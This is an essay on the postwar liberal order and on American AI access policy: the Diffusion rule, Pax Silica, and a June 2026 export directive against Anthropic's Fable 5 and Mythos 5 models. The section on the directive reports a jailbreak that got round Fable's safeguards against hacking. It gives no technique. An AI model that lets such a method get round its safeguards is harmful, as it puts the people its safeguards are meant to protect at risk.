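The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* (2018), a collection of declassified records, includes a September 1993 State Department memorandum with a timetable for enlarging NATO. Central Europe would join first, and Ukraine, Belarus and Russia would follow in 2005. Lynn Davis and Stephen Flanagan, who wrote the memorandum, compared the task of "containing and coopting Russian power" with the way NATO had absorbed Germany. The Defense Department rejected the timetable, and the administration instead chose the Partnership for Peace, a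 programme of military cooperation open to all European countries, including Russia.

On 22 October 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told President Boris Yeltsin that the Partnership for Peace was for everyone, and that NATO was not drawing up a list of new members. Yeltsin replied, "this is genius!" Christopher also mentioned membership as a more distant possibility, and he later wrote that Yeltsin had misunderstood him. Less than three months after that meeting, Bill Clinton told Central European leaders in Prague that the partnership was a "track that will lead to NATO membership". In May 1995 Yeltsin told Clinton that he saw "nothing but humiliation for Russia" in enlargement. Clinton would not slow it down, but he agreed that no new members would join until after the American and Russian presidential elections in 1996.

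Russia could influence when NATO expanded but not whether it did. Historians still argue over whether Western leaders promised Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 that NATO would not expand. Yeltsin's complaints suggest that any reassurance Soviet leaders drew from Western institutions that year did not last.

It is hard to say what Washington should have done instead. Refusing to admit Poland to NATO to please Moscow would have left another country unprotected, and the Polish president, Lech Wałęsa, told Clinton that Russia held a pen in one hand and a grenade in the other. If Russia had joined, the allies would have had to help defend its territory in Europe, and it could have blocked any joint action. But the Western allies had at least as much reason to fear Germany in 1955, and they dealt with that fear by admitting West Germany. West Germany was much easier to absorb than Russia, though, because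 it was part of a divided country and had foreign troops on its soil.

China had a seat at the IMF but few votes. In 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to move about six per cent of quotas to emerging economies. The American government had helped to negotiate the change, but the United States also held a veto over it, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. China's share then rose from under 4 per cent to about 6. Japan still had a slightly larger share, though its economy was less than half the size of China's.

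In *Whither the Liberal International Order?* (2020), the political scientist David Lake suggests that this gap may be one reason China has started building its own institutions. The first large one was the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. Britain, France and Germany joined it despite American objections, and Lake thinks the United States was wrong to stay out.

### Why the wider order ran into trouble

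Ikenberry thinks the order's success damaged it. Its Cold War members were few, and they trusted one another. "Inside, it was warm; outside, it was cold", Ikenberry writes. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the order inside became the framework for nearly everyone, which caused two problems. The old bargains about who leads and who pays did not suit the new members, who wanted more authority, and no new bargain replaced the old ones. The order also stopped feeling like a community that kept its members safe, and to French or American workers whose wages had stalled, it came to look like a set of rules for moving capital around.

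This explanation fits the WTO better than NATO. Trade negotiators found it much harder to agree once China, India and Brazil had to consent. But NATO's worst quarrel has been over Trump's threats to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. The United States and Denmark are both founding members, so the newcomers did not cause the quarrel. Ikenberry could answer that the workers' grievances helped elect Trump, in which case the second problem he identifies is more relevant to the alliance than the first.

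Mearsheimer's theory predicts no bounded order under unipolarity, because the only great power has no rival to organise against and any order it leads includes every great power. Russia's exclusion from NATO did not make the American order of the 1990s bounded in his sense, because he did not count Russia as a great power at the time. Yeltsin would probably have disagreed, since he complained to Clinton of a new line across Europe.

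With no rival to stop it, the United States was also free to remake other countries, but Mearsheimer thinks the attempt was certain to fail. Nationalists resist foreigners who tell them how to govern themselves, and voters at home resent institutions that take decisions away from their own governments. Open trade eliminated many Western jobs and helped China grow into a new rival to the United States.

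American wars partly support his view. Lake counts three major ones between 1991 and 2020, in the Persian Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq, and thinks the last two were fought partly to promote democracy. He adds that Washington relied on force and temporary coalitions in the Middle East and did not deepen institutions there like those it had built in Europe. But the remaking was selective. A country could reform its markets and join the WTO without holding free elections, as China and Saudi Arabia did. Lake calls this an "à la carte" order.

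### What Lake and Mearsheimer expected

Lake expected the liberal order to survive but shrink to its original core in North America, Europe and north-east Asia. It would compete with a Chinese-led group of countries that had borrowed from Beijing under its Belt and Road programme. He imagined a "Western 5G" world and a "Huawei 5G" world whose mobile networks would not connect to each other, and he thought the two blocs would emerge within a few years.

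In *Bound to Fail*, Mearsheimer also forecast a thin international order, in which all the great powers would cooperate on arms control and the world economy, alongside two thick bounded orders, one American and one Chinese. The bounded orders would compete much as the Western and Soviet blocs had.

Both men were right that the United States and China would become more hostile rivals in trade and technology. Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains, may be the closest thing to the technological bloc they expected. Neither forecast describes the Western side well. Lake saw American and European interests drifting apart and Trump abandoning agreements, yet still expected the core to hold. His first principle for that core is that its members settle their disputes with one another peacefully. By March 2025, Chatham House (2025) was describing an American "outright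 rejection of the very order the US created" and noting Trump's threats to annex Canada, Greenland and the Panama Canal.

The institutions' formal membership, meanwhile, has not shrunk. NATO still has 32 members and the WTO 166. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, predicts overlapping regional orders with weak universal institutions at the centre. That outcome is further from a compact Western core than the one Lake forecast.

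American conduct since 2025 also counts against the claim that rivalry produced American restraint. If the Soviet threat made Washington careful with its allies, a growing Chinese threat should have had a similar effect, but an American president threatened to take an ally's territory. NATO's treaty and council had not changed, so institutions alone were not enough to prevent this either. A defender of the rivalry argument could say that China frightens Americans less than the Soviet Union did, or that Europe matters less in a contest centred on Asia. The second answer is plausible for Denmark, but it does not explain why Washington would antagonise Canada.

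According to India's World, Mearsheimer expects China, Russia and the United States to remain the only great powers for the next fifty years. He regards the alignment between Beijing and Moscow as an anomaly, because Russia and the United States would otherwise have good reason to work together against China. He blames the alignment on the war in Ukraine, which he traces to NATO's expansion in the unipolar years.

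### Carney's speech at Davos

On 20 January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum that the order was going through "a rupture, not a transition". In *'The Old Order is Not Coming Back'*, Carney (2026) also conceded much of the revisionists' argument. He said that countries like Canada had known the story of the rules-based order was "partially false". They knew that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, that trade rules applied unevenly, and that the force of international law depended on who was accused and who was hurt.

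Outsiders had made these complaints for decades, but they carried more weight from Carney because Canada was a founding member of both GATT and NATO. He said Canada had "largely avoided calling out the gaps between rhetoric and reality" because American power provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. This supports the suspicion that good treatment of allies made it easier for Washington to mistreat others. His account is one politician's recollection, and he was arguing for a new policy, but few heads of government have admitted as much.

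Carney argued that the arrangement had ended because great powers were now using tariffs, finance and supply chains against countries like his own, not because it was unfair to outsiders. He wanted middle powers to act together, since a country that negotiates alone with a dominant state does so "from weakness". America's Asian allies had been in that position since the 1950s. Canada was already looking for other partners. It had signed twelve trade and security deals in six months and had agreed on a strategic partnership with China a few days earlier.

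The audience gave Carney a standing ovation, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, praised the speech. Trump replied the next day that "Canada lives because of the United States" (Berry and Shelton, 2026, *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*). He had earlier called Carney Canada's "governor" and repeatedly said that the country would become the 51st American state.

Thorsten Benner, director of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, wrote the most thorough reply, *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026). He thought Carney's admission of double standards was overdue, and recalled South Africans listening with horror as a German praised the rules-based order. But he rejected Carney's comparison of America's allies to a Czech greengrocer who displays a communist slogan to stay out of trouble. He argued that nobody had forced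 Canada or Germany to praise American leadership. They had security and open markets, and they could oppose the Iraq War without fear of the consequences. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, even won the 2002 election by opposing it.

Benner used the Iraq war to argue that America's allies were fortunate, but it also bears on whether American restraint toward them outlived the Soviet threat. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, an outsider, and largely tolerated the allies who had tried to stop the invasion. It was still treating allies and outsiders differently more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the Soviet threat could no longer explain the difference.

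He also complained that Carney had hardly mentioned Chinese coercion. When Beijing punished Japan over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, Canada and Europe had shown no measurable solidarity. Middle powers that will not take risks for one another remain easy to divide.

### Three leaders in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, ten months after Carney's speech, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. It was the first three-way meeting between leaders of the United States, China and Russia. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their agreement. One of its four numbered points is a plan to produce more refined fuel, and the others cover the United Nations, the immunity of officials and nuclear weapons.

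The three repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had issued the same sentence in 1985. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that all five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The dialogue has no date or agenda. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired on 5 February, and the declaration does not replace it.

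The point on the United Nations commits the three countries to reforms that would help it respond to global challenges, but names no specific reforms. The most specific passage, on courts, calls state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. None of the three belongs to that court, which issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023. Croucher contrasts this passage with the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, when troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. Maduro is now claiming immunity there, and the US government replies that it stopped recognising him as president in 2019. That argument would make immunity depend on whether a great power approves of the person claiming it.

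Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought the attack on courts was the most interesting part and summed it up as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the text does not mention AI. China's foreign minister promised further coordination among officials.

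Eyal's summary fits the passage on courts, since weak states have few other ways to hold a powerful leader to account. It fits the rest of the summit less well, because the three leaders dictated very little. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026) note in *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* that the text omits Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Ukraine's president had feared a deal made without his country, but none emerged.

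The meeting could be seen as a sign of the thin international order Mearsheimer predicted, though it is thinner than the Cold War version. The Cold War superpowers signed treaties limiting their weapons, while these three promised only to talk. There is less evidence in the meeting of the rival blocs he expected. America's European allies met separately in Berlin that day, and Trump called a gathering of allies to discuss Ukraine after speaking to Putin and Xi.

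## Which countries the United States has let in on AI

Since January 2025 the United States has set several rules on which countries may have its most advanced AI chips and models. Giving a country access does not necessarily mean that the United States will show restraint toward it. On 7 January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark and talked of using "economic force" to absorb Canada. Six days later Joe Biden's outgoing administration put Denmark and Canada on a list of 18 countries that could buy American AI chips almost without limit. Switzerland was not on the list, though it had little to fear from the United States beyond restricted access to chips.

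### The Diffusion rule and its three groups

The list was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued on 13 January 2025. Companies need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train and run the most advanced AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, so Washington can control their export even though factories in Taiwan make them. The rule sorted other countries into three groups.

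| Group | Countries | Chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies | The equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with ways to get more |
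| Barred group | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes | None |

A middle-group government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit. The big American cloud companies could get general permission to build data centres abroad, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent of it in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

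Only 15 of America's 34 partners in the club were on the list of close partners. All 14 of NATO's formerly communist members went into the middle group, as did Greece, Iceland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey. Poland's access to chips was capped even though it spent a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member. The rule also divided the European Union's single market, putting 10 members in the top group and 17 in the middle one. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the rule came out.

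The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a replacement, but over the following months Washington mostly made separate decisions about particular buyers.

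Older rules from 2022 and 2023 stayed in place, requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to China and more than forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, to approved customers in China if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026. The Diffusion rule would have set a published limit for the Emirates and allowed no sales to China.

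The Diffusion rule treated many allies poorly, but they knew what access they would have. When Washington decides sale by sale, a government's access depends on what it can offer at the time. The Gulf monarchies had money and cheap energy to offer, and they did well. A poorer country in the rule's middle group could in theory get more chips than before, but it no longer had any assurance of how many.

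### How Pax Silica grew

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a State Department initiative in which governments sign a short declaration on supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, and then look for joint projects. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), seven countries signed it in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

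India was missing, and its main opposition party blamed the prime minister, Narendra Modi. India signed ten weeks later, on 20 February 2026, after Qatar and the Emirates had joined in January. At the ceremony Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said that India and the United States shared a "pro-innovation approach" to AI, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed to another American motive. American officials worried that India was becoming dependent on Chinese technology and that the Emirates were working with China on AI, so the United States had limited time to offer them an alternative. Carnegie called Pax Silica a "volte-face" from the Diffusion rule, because it offered partners access that the rule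 had rationed, and Pax Silica had no licensing requirements at that point.

Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed in the spring. Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries joined in the last week of June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the European Union had signed as well. The news agency IANS counted 24 member countries on 26 June in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, after Italy had joined. Totals depend on whether they include the United States and the European Union. With both, there were 27 signatories in November. Canada, Estonia and Taiwan were observers.

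Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so AI supply chains can hardly work without it. It takes part in Pax Silica without having signed, as the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* notes. This is probably because most members do not recognise its government. Canada has no such problem, and the Diffusion rule treated it as a close partner, but it has stayed an observer while Carney looks for partners other than the United States.

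On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, ten of the signatories went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out what the members want to protect and proposes working groups to protect it. The ten were the earliest of the signatories, namely the original seven plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. None was a member of the European Union.

| Line | Partner countries inside | Of these, in the club | Outside the club |
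|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, top group (January 2025) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Pax Silica Declaration (by November 2026) | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The table leaves out the United States and the European Union, which signed in its own right. It shows that access to American AI follows the old alliances less closely than it did under Biden. Five of the nine partners in San Francisco (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were in the middle group of the Diffusion rule, which would have limited how many chips they could buy.

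Usefulness explains the membership better than shared values do. Japan and South Korea make chips and the materials for them, Australia and Chile have minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. The declaration does not mention democracy or human rights, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan are not democracies. The North Atlantic Treaty did mention democracy in its preamble, although Portugal signed it while under Salazar's dictatorship.

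### What members promise and what Washington promises

The members promise fairly little. In the December text, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, they agree to reduce "coercive dependencies", to coordinate how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, and to keep networks and data centres free from control by "countries or entities of concern". They also plan to act together against subsidised overproduction and dumping. The text doesn't name China, but these commitments all address common Western complaints about Chinese policy.

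A version on the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* page is milder. It changes "coercive" dependencies to "excessive" ones, has members cooperate on enforcement rather than coordinate it, and drops both the mention of countries of concern and a paragraph praising Trump's economic diplomacy. These changes make the declaration easier for a government that trades heavily with China to sign, which may explain them. They also suggest that a country thinking of joining had some influence over the wording, if not over American policy.

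A separate statement on AI, which 35 countries had signed by late June, is more demanding. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), its signatories commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. American companies sell AI worldwide, so they have much to gain if other governments regulate it lightly.

In return, the December signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They promise only to try, and each government decides for itself which partners it trusts. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), another IANS report, says Washington has added 50 million dollars in foreign aid, a platform called Pax Pass to speed the movement of goods for AI supply chains, and a training programme with Stanford University. In March the United States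 had also announced plans to put 250 million dollars into a supply-chain investment fund. Both sums are very small compared with the Marshall Plan.

The December Pax Silica text does not limit what the United States may do. It has no council, no vote and no way to settle disputes, and it does not require Washington to consult anyone before cutting off a member's chips. CoCom had no treaty either, but any member could keep an item off the common list by objecting, whereas Washington can go ahead despite a Pax Silica member's objection.

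The San Francisco Declaration adds definitions and five working groups. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) explains that the signatories want to protect two kinds of asset. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". Critical infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The working groups will deal with policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure supply hubs, and security. The signatories also call for action against economic coercion, but they seem to mean coercion by outsiders, not the pressure on allies that Carney described in Davos. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no treaty-style legal obligations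 and no new tariffs or trade bans. The working groups could still give members more say over time, since NATO also built most of its organisation after its members had signed the treaty.

A dispute in the Philippines shows how bargaining with Washington can go for a small member. The two governments plan a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity and said he had wanted to give investors legal certainty. If Bingcang is right, the Philippines turned down a request it found humiliating and stayed in the group, even though it has little power. But it bargained alone, much as it had over American bases during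 the Cold War.

Most European governments did not bargain together, although they could have. Sweden, Finland and Norway each signed before the European Union did. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe weakens its position by lacking a common policy on chips, even though the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The Dutch government attended the December summit but signed only in June, while it was still arguing with Washington about ASML's sales to China. The Commission did not want to rely on Pax Silica alone, and shortly before signing it proposed a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own industry.

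### China's objection

Ten days after the San Francisco meeting, Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run by China's science ministry, published a commentary by two of its writers. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the ten countries of "building an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. It argues that AI depends on cooperation across borders, because programmers everywhere contribute to open-source software, many countries make parts of the hardware, and companies need varied markets to use AI in. Excluding China, it says, would therefore raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of customers. It adds that a few countries should not decide how to govern a technology that concerns all humanity.

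The State Department had already rejected the charge of exclusion, calling Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", as quoted in LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*. That is hard to reconcile with the December text, whose signatories wanted their networks free from countries of concern. But the Chinese newspaper also exaggerates when it calls the San Francisco Declaration a blockade, since the declaration bans no trade. Most of the exclusion comes from American chip controls, which are several years older.

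Its economic argument has some force. CoCom's members quarrelled for decades over how much trade to give up, and the Dutch have the same worry about ASML. But China also competes for the same partners. It leads a group of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both. This overlap gives smaller countries some room to bargain, but Washington may not put up with it for long. In August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials intended to tell partners to pick a side.

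### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 dispute over two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, tested the promise of access. Anthropic, an American AI company, had built both from the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected users. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic worked with the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards.

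On 12 June 2026, the American government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it shut the models down for all customers the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

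The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

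In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American-based companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic offered to let federal officials test new models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

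*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Its treatment of allies was also new. The Diffusion rule had put Britain, India and China in three different categories, but the directive put them all in one. A British official who had helped to test Fable's safeguards lost access on the same terms as a Chinese or Russian citizen. When the government began to relax the order, it started with US-based organisations.

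On 25 June, with the directive still in force, American officials hosted the second Pax Silica summit in Washington. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed the statement on AI that day. Many of them had also signed the declaration, which lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies its members hope to work on together, but their citizens could not legally use the best one on the American market. The declaration gave them no grounds for complaint, because Washington had promised only to try.

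The directive does not prove that officials saw Britain as a threat. Export law gives the government power over what foreigners receive, including foreigners inside the United States, but much less power over what Americans use at home. Officials who wanted a model off the market quickly may have used export law because it was the most readily available option. For most of the eighteen days, the effect was the same for an engineer in Ohio as for one in Manchester. Still, officials could have exempted close allies, as the Diffusion rule did, but they either decided against it or didn't think of it.

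The episode also weakens one of Ikenberry's reasons for trusting a democracy, which is that its decisions are visible and rarely come without warning. Allied users lost access within hours, and the government had not told even the company why. American openness helped only afterwards, when Anthropic published its objections and the press covered the dispute.

The controls lasted only eighteen days, so they are weak evidence that Washington means to keep its best models from its allies. Their quick end is also weak evidence of allied influence, because in Bove's account the settlement was between the American government and an American company, and both had strong reasons to reach one. Hundreds of millions of people had been using the model, and Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Allies benefited because they were customers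 the company wanted back. They could not count on that commercial interest if the government restricted a model that no company had put on sale.

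## Who would be inside an AI leader's circle of restraint

A government can let foreigners use its AI without promising anything about how it might use AI against them. No country has yet had a commanding lead in AI, so there is no direct evidence of how such a leader would behave. The postwar record is a rough guide, because shared threat, usefulness, regime type, identity and bargaining power together explain much of how the United States sorted other countries after 1945.

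### Six countries and five factors

The table applies these factors to six countries, assuming that the United States leads in AI and China is its main rival. "Yes" means that the factor alone would put a country inside the circle. The table is only illustrative, and another reader could fill in several cells differently. The step from Cold War cases to AI is an inference that none of the proposals discussed below tests.

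| Country | Shared threat | Usefulness | Regime type | Identity | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Nigeria | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The Netherlands does well mainly because of ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Britain shares intelligence with Washington more closely than almost any other country, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* credits it with a niche in chip design, but Britain has nothing as hard to replace as ASML. The Emirates bring energy and state money, but they are hereditary monarchies that have worked with China on AI, so only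 their usefulness clearly counts in their favour. India holds elections, trains many engineers and has a border dispute with China in which soldiers on both sides died in 2020.

Identity is the hardest factor to judge. The entries follow the ties of language, ancestry and alliance that guided American officials in the 1940s. Indian-born executives have run Microsoft and Google for much of the past decade, so the "No" for India may already be out of date.

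The factors protect Nigeria least. It has more than 200 million people, has held elections since 1999 and has some lithium and tin, but no chip factory depends on it and it could not easily hurt the United States. In November 2025 Trump threatened to send troops into Nigeria over killings of Christians there. The next month American forces bombed Islamist militants in the north-west, with the Nigerian government's consent.

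After 1945, threat and usefulness mostly decided which countries got an American guarantee, while bargaining power did more to decide which got a say. If that pattern held, an American AI leader would consult the Dutch and the British, look after the Emirates for as long as they were useful, and court India without giving it much influence. Nigeria would get little protection or influence. China would be outside the club, but it has hundreds of nuclear weapons and refines most of the world's rare earths. The leader might therefore treat China more carefully than Nigeria, much as the United States avoided open war with the Soviet Union while overthrowing governments that could not retaliate.

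American access rules match parts of this. The Diffusion rule of January 2025 put the Netherlands and Britain in its top group and the Emirates, India and Nigeria in the middle, as the identity column would suggest, and it barred China as a rival. According to the Atlantic Council, India and the Emirates objected to a scheme that kept them at least a generation behind the best technology. Membership in Pax Silica follows usefulness instead. Britain, India and the Emirates joined early. The Atlantic Council noted that the Dutch at first declined to sign despite continued American overtures. They joined only in June 2026. Nigeria and China are still outside, though Nigeria would have joined before the Emirates if membership depended on regime type.

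The Netherlands is not in the smaller group that signed the San Francisco Declaration, although it has more bargaining power over chips than most of the signatories. A country that the leader needs can stay out without much risk, so a missing signature may be a sign of strength. The export order of June 2026 fits none of the columns, because for eighteen days it treated citizens of all six countries alike.

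### What a leader might stop needing from its allies

Postwar Washington had practical reasons to keep its allies content. It wanted West German soldiers, air bases in the Azores and customers for American factories. Advanced AI might replace some of these. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay about what governments should do as AI improves, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to making drones and ten million to intelligence. A country with that workforce would have less use for an ally's army or spies.

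In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expect chips to replace population as a source of national power. Anthropic points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. Dependence on allied soldiers has similarly limited leading states, and AI could weaken that limit too.

In Ikenberry's account, the victor binds itself partly because it expects its advantage to fade. An AI leader might expect its lead to grow, because better AI helps build still better AI. Patell and Guest note that a small lead might compound into a much larger one. A government that expected this would have little reason to give up freedom of action now for favourable rules later.

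For now, though, the United States needs its partners a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues treat its dependence on Taiwanese chip factories as a serious weakness, and those factories need Dutch machines. The Atlantic Council adds that Pax Silica's members rely on countries outside the group for raw minerals, which Australia and India cannot supply alone. It proposes a fund to build refineries in the producing countries. That would give some poorer states more to bargain with, although buyers of copper and bauxite quickly found other suppliers in the 1970s.

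Allies can also threaten to withhold their consent. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists threats they could make if the United States tried to build artificial general intelligence alone. They could stop selling chipmaking machines to the United States, sell them to China, keep American AI out of their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could also start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought admits that many of these steps look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all influence.

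Even countries with no leading AI company have some leverage over the companies that sell to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that cannot regulate a model where it is developed, but whose market, rules or regional influence can affect how companies deploy it. India's market is a good example. This leverage lasts only while the leader wants the sales. If a state had its own chip factories and AI was expanding its economy very fast, it could do without Indian customers more easily than General Motors could have done without European ones in 1950.

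The allies therefore have most of their bargaining power before the AI leader's lead becomes decisive. Today the Netherlands could insist on being consulted in exchange for supplying ASML's machines, but it could probably get much less once American companies had learned to make the machines themselves.

### A leader without a rival

A decisive lead in AI would look more like Mearsheimer's unipolarity than the Cold War, so the leader would not need a club to help it compete. It might keep one out of habit, as the United States kept NATO after 1991, but recent US threats against Denmark suggest that allies can't rely much on habit.

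This worry assumes a much larger lead than the present one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and assumes that existing trends continue. Amodei thinks that a country even three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, but seven months is only about a fifth of that gap. If China stays this close, the United States will still want allies to help it compete, and the more likely result is a bounded order much like the old one. The main uncertainty is whether AI that speeds up AI research would stretch the lead from months to years before China could respond.

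Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would wait to see how an AI leader behaved. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case bombing data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. The leader would restrain itself out of fear, as the superpowers did during the Cold War, and its restraint would cover countries able to carry out the sabotage. China could do so, but Nigeria almost certainly could not, and the Emirates would have to rely on another country to do it.

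### Companies that own the models

The American government owned the atomic bomb in 1945, but today's leading AI models belong to private companies, which have a commercial reason to keep selling to countries such as Britain and India. This helps to explain why allied users got their access back in June 2026. Allied governments still got no vote, though, and a company that sells a weaker model abroad can still supply a stronger one to the Pentagon.

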